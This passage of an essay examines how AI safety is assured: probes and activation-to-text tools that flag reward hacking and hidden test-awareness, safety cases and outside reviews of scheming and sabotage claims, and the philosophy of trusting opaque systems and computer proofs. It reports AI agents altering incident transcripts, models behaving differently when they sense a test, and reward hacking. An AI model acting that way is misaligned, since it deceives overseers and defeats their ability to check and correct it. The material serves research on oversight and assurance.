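A monitor that reads internal activity might also fail in different cases from one that reads text. The simplest kind is a probe. It takes the numbers a₁, …, aₘ from one layer of the network and calculates

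score = w₁a₁ + … + wₘaₘ

Probes are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says the probes are efficient enough to use in real time.

A probe can detect only what its designers thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One network turns a list of a model's internal numbers into a written description, and a second network tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Both networks start as copies of the model under study. Training rewards them when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, which is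 harder to achieve if the description leaves out something important.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two networks could converge on wording that scores well in training but misleads a person, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test, though its output didn't mention this. An auditor who read only the transcripts would have missed these cases, which affect how much anyone should rely on the other test results.

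Inspecting a model's internals can also show that a passed test was misleading. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a developer who only asked the model questions might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

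On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main aim had been to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

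According to Lindsey, translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and tools that do this now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production. But the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also turned away from complete explanation.

Some researchers think the outlook for full explanation is improving. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable faults in their design and in the tools for studying them. Researchers had found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of one well-known image network, but after ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A companion study of language models, *Neurons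 as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that their neurons have concise descriptions too. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a trained classifier.

Even if researchers could correctly describe every neuron, they would still not know what millions of them do in combination. For now, interpretability is much better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. If auditors search a model's internal activity and find no sign of deception, the value of that result depends on how reliably their tools detect deception. They can measure this on models deliberately trained to deceive, but deception that arises by itself may look different inside the network. Ruling out a behaviour takes something like the compact proofs that researchers have produced for small transformers but haven't managed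 for large models.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

None of this evidence is enough on its own to justify using a system, so engineers need a way to combine it. A safety case does this with a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They complain that recent safety cases for AI often skip the argument. For example, one published framework gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

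Take the hospital that uses a language model to sort appointment requests by urgency. Suppose it adds a second model, which rereads every request that the first one marks as routine, and a nurse promptly sees whatever either model marks as urgent. The hospital claims that over the next six months at one clinic, at most 1 in 10,000 requests will be urgent and go unnoticed. Its safety case might look like this:

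| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software loses no request, and shows a nurse everything that either model marks as urgent | A proof about the code |
| The first model marks an urgent request as routine at most once in 1,000 requests | A test in which nurses sorted 3,000 recent requests and found no such error |
| **The second model catches at least 90% of those errors (weakest link)** | A test on errors that staff made up |
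| Requests over the next six months will resemble those in the tests | A monitoring record, in which nurses recheck a random sample every week |

Given the proof, an urgent request can go unnoticed only if both models miss it. That happens at most 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 of the time. The weekly samples give some warning if conditions change.

The second model's 90% catch rate is the least reliable figure because the nurses found no real errors to test it on. Staff invented some instead, and these may be easier to catch. Real errors will be requests that misled one language model, such as a heart attack that the patient describes as indigestion, and these are the most likely to mislead another. If the second model catches only half of them, 1 in 2,000 requests could be urgent and go unnoticed, which is five times the limit.

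The hospital could avoid the problem by testing both models together. If nurses sorted 30,000 requests and found none that both models had missed, the rule of three would support the claim without assuming that the models fail independently. At one minute per request, the sorting would take nurses 500 hours. Testing this way isn't feasible for a target of one in a billion, so anyone with such a target has to multiply separate failure rates and justify treating the failures as independent.

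The monitoring record can also be out of date. An outbreak of a new disease could change the requests overnight, and a weekly sample might not show the change until some patients had waited too long.

### What reviewers have found

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a harder case, in which a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. It considers the risk that the agent would secretly pursue its own goals. Building the safety case led the researchers to change the system as well as the argument. Several difficulties concerned timing: how long the company takes to respond once it detects a problem, whether the agent becomes more capable while the claim is still in force, and what happens to code already inside robots that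 customers have bought. The researchers also found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which AI developers don't currently supply.

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind's reasoning is that such harm would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that the model lacks at least one of these. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the safety case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They could not tell whether it was written for research or for a real decision.

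The reviewers praised the case's openness but found serious gaps. The case doesn't define "severe harm" or explain how widely Google would use the model internally. They also found counterexamples to the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, both without any stealth. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model performs poorly on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the same abilities in use.

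METR has reviewed a series of risk reports in which Anthropic makes similar arguments. The first review, METR (2025), covered the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but called several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic's assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour. METR was more confident that the risk was low because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

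METR (2026) separately reviewed the risk that the same model would automate research and development, and again accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

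In the two reviews of Opus 4.6, METR relied partly on evidence from outside Anthropic's case, such as the model's public record and its limited abilities. Both kinds of evidence are reasonable grounds for confidence in that model, but neither applies to a more capable replacement.

Readers also have to take some of METR's work on trust. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, recommends making such assessments a regular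 practice throughout the industry.

Outside reviews of ordinary business systems face different obstacles. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried a review process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They learned from interviews that the company had built its tool partly because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and that a housing worker who wanted to know the system's effects had no way to find out. But they did not examine either system's data or performance measurements, and the company had already retired its tool. A lawyer at a large car company, whom they consulted as an expert, couldn't imagine any of the organisations the lawyer had worked with agreeing to such a review.

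### The comparison with aviation

Aircraft makers also combine several kinds of evidence, but they start much earlier. Feakins and colleagues point out that an airliner is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks throughout development, and that tests are only one step in showing this. They argue that AI developers tend to build a model first and then look for reasons to think it safe.

Aviation safety starts with design rules. For example, an airliner must be able to continue its take-off after losing an engine, so a single failure that nobody predicted need not be fatal. Engineers then test the parts, for instance by firing dead birds into running engines. They also prove some properties of the software. In 2003 the analysis tool Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's 132,000-line main flight-control program would never divide by zero or make certain other errors while running. Once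 the aircraft is in service, crews report near misses, and official investigators study every serious accident.

This system can still fail. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software that pushed the nose down relied on a single sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the fleet in March 2019. But the flight recorders let investigators work out what had happened, and regulators let no 737 MAX return to service without a correction.

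AI developers have nothing as mature at any of these stages. They have few design rules that limit what a single failure can do, and existing proofs are about the software around a model. Lessons from incidents also last longer in aviation because an aircraft design may fly for decades, while a developer may replace a language model within months.

The July break-in shows that AI incidents are still hard to investigate. The OpenAI agents had altered some of the transcripts that investigators relied on. Henry reports that METR also couldn't run the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Developers could fix much of this now by keeping logs that their agents can't change and preserving a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident.

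## Is it reasonable to trust a system without proof or explanation?

METR relied partly on Claude Opus 4.6's track record in public use when it accepted that the model posed a low risk of catastrophe. It did so without a proof or a full explanation of how the model works. Premise 1 is that trusting a system in high-stakes use requires assurance about untested situations. Philosophers disagree about whether a good track record can provide that assurance, and some argue that people believe computer-checked proofs on similar grounds.

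Trust is an attitude people take, while trustworthiness depends on the thing they rely on, and either can exist without the other. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. The proof was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem by computer in 1976, but some mathematicians refused to believe them. In *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Secco and Pereira (2017) retell Appel's account of an early talk, at which people over 40 could not be convinced that a computer proof could be correct, and people under 40 could not be convinced by 700 pages of hand calculation. How much people trust an AI system is similarly poor evidence of how trustworthy it is.

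### Processes too long to follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know everything relevant to whether its result is right. The process is *essentially* opaque if no human could know all of this. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) interprets the definition in terms of steps that a person cannot reach or check. A program that only prints a greeting isn't opaque to an engineer who knows the hardware, but a large simulation of an epidemic is opaque to everyone, even if people wrote every line of it, because it takes too many steps for anyone to check.

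Another reason trained networks are opaque is that nobody can state the rule they follow, as Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Even someone with unlimited time to read the calculation might not understand it.

Under Durán and Formanek's *computational reliabilism*, a person can be justified in believing a simulation's result without following every step that produced it. The simulation only has to be reliable, meaning that it gives true results most of the time. If people had to follow every step first, scientists could not reasonably believe most of what their computers calculate. In an example that Durán and Formanek borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good cup of coffee from a reliable espresso machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a good cup that a bad machine makes by luck does not.

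In the traditional version of this theory, the machine only has to be reliable, and nobody has to know that it is. Durán and Formanek think researchers should also be able to give reasons for calling a method reliable. They list four sources of such reasons, which are harder to find for language models:

| Source | For a simulation | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The program solves its equations correctly, and the results match measurements | There are no equations for the task, so testers can only compare answers with known ones |
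| Robustness | Models built in different ways give the same result | Models may agree because they learned from the same text |
| Track record | Earlier uses succeeded or failed | Developers may replace the model within months |
| Expert knowledge | Specialists judge the method, though this is weak evidence by itself | Specialists can judge many answers, but not the method |

Each source has to be reliable too. For example, a simulation will mislead its users if its random number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

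Their theory also leaves premise 1 largely intact. A reliable process gives people reason to expect success only in similar situations, so the espresso machine's record is no evidence that it can make soup. Someone who relies on a record still needs a reason to think the untested situations resemble the tested ones.

Understanding a system can justify predictions far beyond the conditions covered by its track record. Nguyen gives the example of gravity in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. The theory that describes falling objects on Earth also describes the Moon's orbit. A theory can extend this far only if it is correct, and deep learning has few theories that predict reliably so far from the conditions in which researchers developed them.

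### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know for certain how lithium steadies people's moods. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that medicine should not require AI to be explainable. When doctors know little about the causes of a disease, London argues, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

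London adds that a doctor's judgement is often opaque because it comes from associations that the doctor can't fully describe. A blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths, and London calls it a "lethal prejudice". London instead recommends approving each system for specific tasks on which testers have measured its accuracy, comparing it with standard care in trials, and continuing to audit it afterwards.

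Rudin (2018) takes the opposite view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Developers often try to explain a black box after building it, but Rudin wants them to build models that people can read from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and that most people who use machine learning don't try to build a readable model.

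Rudin's argument is most plausible when a decision depends on a few meaningful quantities, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. No one has built a readable model that can translate a novel or write an operating system. The argument is therefore a reason to keep language models out of some decisions, but it doesn't show that readable models can replace them in everything they do.

Both sides can learn from a case that London discusses. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about who dies under normal care, which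 was all its data could show. London also argues that people should use such a system only for the question it has been tested on.

That is sound advice, but it depends on someone noticing the difference between the two questions. Suppose a hospital used the network to decide whom to send home. Tests on past records would confirm its accuracy, because those patients had received the same extra care. A trial would expose the mistake, but perhaps only after patients with asthma had died. Someone who could read the model might find the mistake before any patient was at risk.

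*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends readable models against the charge that preferring them to more accurate black boxes is a "lethal prejudice". Whether a readable model leads to more deaths depends partly on what doctors do with it. Suppose that among 10,000 patients with a disease, a black box misses 500 and a readable model misses 1,000. If doctors who can see the readable model's reasons correct more than half of its misses, without adding mistakes of their own, fewer patients go undiagnosed than with the black box alone. Hospitals can find out which model works better only by testing doctors with each, so London is right that the choice should depend on results.

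### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A drug does not behave differently because it is in a trial, and pharmacies sell the same molecule that researchers tested. By contrast, some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, and developers often retrain a model in response to its test results. The closest medical comparison is an antibiotic, which can pass every trial and later stop working because bacteria have become resistant. Similarly, people look for new ways around a model's safeguards, and the original tests can't show how soon they will succeed.

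Drug regulators also approve a medicine for particular conditions and doses. Doctors sometimes prescribe outside these limits, and London notes that their patients often differ from the people in the trials. Even so, aspirin has far fewer uses than a language model.

The biggest difference may be in how researchers count the effects. A drug trial compares people who take the drug with similar people who don't, so it can detect a small increase in a common illness. London mentions a trial of beta-carotene and retinol, two forms of vitamin A supplement, in people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped it early because the people taking the supplements were developing more cancer. A doctor treating patients one at a time would have had little chance of noticing, since some patients would have developed cancer anyway.

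Most everyday use of chatbots has no comparison group. If a chatbot's advice made divorce or bankruptcy slightly more common, the extra cases would look like all the others. A lack of known incidents is therefore much better evidence against dramatic failures than against small increases in common harms.

A narrow AI tool, such as software that only sorts a hospital's appointment requests, can meet the conditions that make drug trials informative. London's argument supports trusting such a system even if nobody can explain it, but not trusting a general-purpose model with a new task just because it has done well at others.

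### Proofs that nobody reads

People also need grounds for believing a proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians rarely find them in formal logic. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues and sends it to referees, and others then restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it. Confidence in the theorem grows as it survives this process. In one case, an American group and a Japanese group published contradictory results about the same object, exchanged proofs, and found no mistake in either. A third group then agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

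De Millo and his co-authors thought proofs about programs could never go through such a process, because they are too long and dull for anyone to read. People would have to accept them on faith or not at all. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would still not know how reliable or safe the program was, or what it would do outside its limits.

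The paper also argues that engineers should aim for reliability instead of perfection. For years, programmers used Reverse Cuthill–McKee, a numerical method, because it worked better than the original Cuthill–McKee method, although nobody had yet proved why. London later applied the same kind of reasoning to aspirin.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later credited the paper with some excellent observations but thought it offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and the unrealistic view of verification's most naive supporters. Tony Hoare, a leading supporter of verification, retreated somewhat in 1995. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that the world did not suffer much from the problems his research was originally meant to solve.

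De Millo and colleagues predicted that no real system would ever pass a verifier, but seL4 and CompCert have. They were right that nobody would read the proofs, but a social process has developed for checking other parts of the work. When the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, its members examined the statement, the files and the checking programs instead of the argument. Programmers also reuse proofs from shared libraries, which De Millo and colleagues did not expect.

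Their objection about specifications has held up better. A requirement starts as an informal idea, so no formal proof can show that the written specification captures it. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, looks back on the paper with mixed feelings but still asks who proves that the specification is correct.

Human checking of proofs is also imperfect. Thomas Hales proved which way of stacking spheres is densest, in a long paper that relied on computer calculations. The journal Science reported that after four years of work, twelve referees were "99 percent" certain the proof was correct. Hales later obtained a formal proof that a computer could check.

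### Did computers bring experiments into mathematics?

Appel and Haken reduced the four-colour theorem to 1,834 configurations and had a computer check each one. This took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody could check the proof without a computer.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem changed what a proof is. Mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, possible to write in formal logic, and short enough for a person to check. He thought the four-colour proof met the first two conditions but not the third. People who believe it rely on carefully written programs usually giving true answers, which they can learn only from experience. Tymoczko concluded that the computer run was a kind of experiment,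 so people know the theorem the way they know a result in physics. Belief in the theorem therefore depends on the computer being reliable, which computational reliabilism also requires for simulations.

Secco and Pereira describe several replies to Tymoczko. Paul Teller held that Tymoczko had confused a proof with how it is checked, since a new way of checking doesn't create a new kind of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted the empirical element but denied that it was new, because people who calculate by hand can also make mistakes. Dag Prawitz agreed that mathematicians know the theorem partly from experience, but added that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's.

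Tyler Burge, whose reply Duede and Davey adopt, compares the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma that morning uses it without first running an experiment to check her memory. Appel and Haken knew exactly what their program was doing, and it carried out the reasoning they would have done themselves. Burge thinks they could likewise accept its answer as a piece of reasoning, provided they had no reason to suspect a fault.

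Duede and Davey apply this to AI. Suppose a neural network that has never misjudged a test case judges all 1,834 configurations to be colourable. Mathematicians would have strong evidence for the four-colour theorem, but no mathematical knowledge of it, because nobody knows what rule the network follows. If an opaque AI instead writes out a formal proof, a program can check it step by step, as a person would. That check gives mathematicians mathematical knowledge of the theorem, even though they understand neither the AI nor the whole proof.

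The condition about suspecting a fault matters more than it used to. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which gave Lean's users a reason for suspicion. On Burge's view, they could no longer rely on that version of the kernel without evidence that their checkers worked. Prawitz's position fits this situation best, because people can have excellent grounds for believing a computer-checked proof even if some of those grounds come from experience.

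A proof may explain very little. Cook (2026) writes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that everyone is satisfied the four-colour theorem is true, though nobody has a proof that lets a reader see why. So even in mathematics, people reasonably believe some results without an explanation.

### What has to work

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that, for computer-assisted proofs, the mathematician Oscar Lanford wanted people to prove the program correct and also understand how the computer rounds numbers and how its operating system works. Hardly anyone could meet this standard on a modern laptop. The essay's extreme example is a 2016 proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a program has checked but no person has read.

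Checking a proof again can replace some of this understanding, depending on what might have gone wrong:

| Possible fault | What helps |
|---|---|
| Hardware makes an error | Running the check on another machine |
| The kernel has a bug | Using a separately written checker, or one with its own proof |
| The theorem's statement is wrong | Having people read it |
| The axioms contradict one another | Nothing conclusive, though long use without a contradiction is reassuring |

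Random hardware errors are the easiest to deal with, because another machine is unlikely to repeat them. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, so a random error on one computer is not a serious worry.

Rerunning the same kernel doesn't help with a kernel bug, because every copy makes the same mistake. The Lean community blog reports that third parties supplied checkers written in different programming languages for the Riemann proof. Other files can matter too, so Sutherland confirmed that 8,322 files from Lean's mathematical library matched the official copies byte for byte.

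Users can also add to what they have to trust without noticing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) builds a bogus proof using a Lean option that lets compiled code do part of the work. A bug in the compiler can then matter as much as one in the kernel. The option adds an axiom, which Lean includes in its list of the proof's assumptions, so a careful user would see it.

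A proof checker cannot detect that people have stated the wrong theorem. It also cannot settle whether the axioms are consistent, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians trust the usual axioms largely because of their track record, since no one has found a contradiction in about a century of use.

Paulson (2023) observes in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that mathematicians already have to trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks why they shouldn't trust some software. In one respect the software is easier to trust, because anyone can rerun it.

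### Differences of degree and kind

Trusting a proof differs only in degree from trusting tests, to the extent that the trust depends on the track record of the tools that checked the proof. That record can mislead people just as a test record can. According to Breitner, Lean's users found very few serious kernel bugs for many years, then several in quick succession in 2026 as AI models became good at looking for them. The earlier record was good partly because nobody had searched as hard.

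The difference in degree is still very large. A kernel applies the same small set of rules to every proof, so its past work is highly relevant to the next one, whereas a language model's next conversation may be unlike any before it.

Proof and testing give different kinds of assurance. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a proof about a program is wrong, perhaps because the checkers share a bug. There is then at least a 99.99% chance that the program meets its specification in every case the proof covers, including cases an attacker chooses. If another program fails independently in 1 in 10,000 uses, a million uses will produce about 100 failures, and an attacker who finds a failing case can repeat it at will. The chance that the proof is wrong does not grow with the number of uses, but if it is wrong, every copy of the program may have the same fault.

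It can therefore be reasonable to trust a system without a proof or an explanation, as patients do when they take lithium. Premise 1 is right that people who rely on a system need some assurance about untested cases. A good record provides it when those cases resemble the tested ones and people can tolerate the remaining failures. A record alone is not enough when an attacker can choose the cases or a single failure would be catastrophic.
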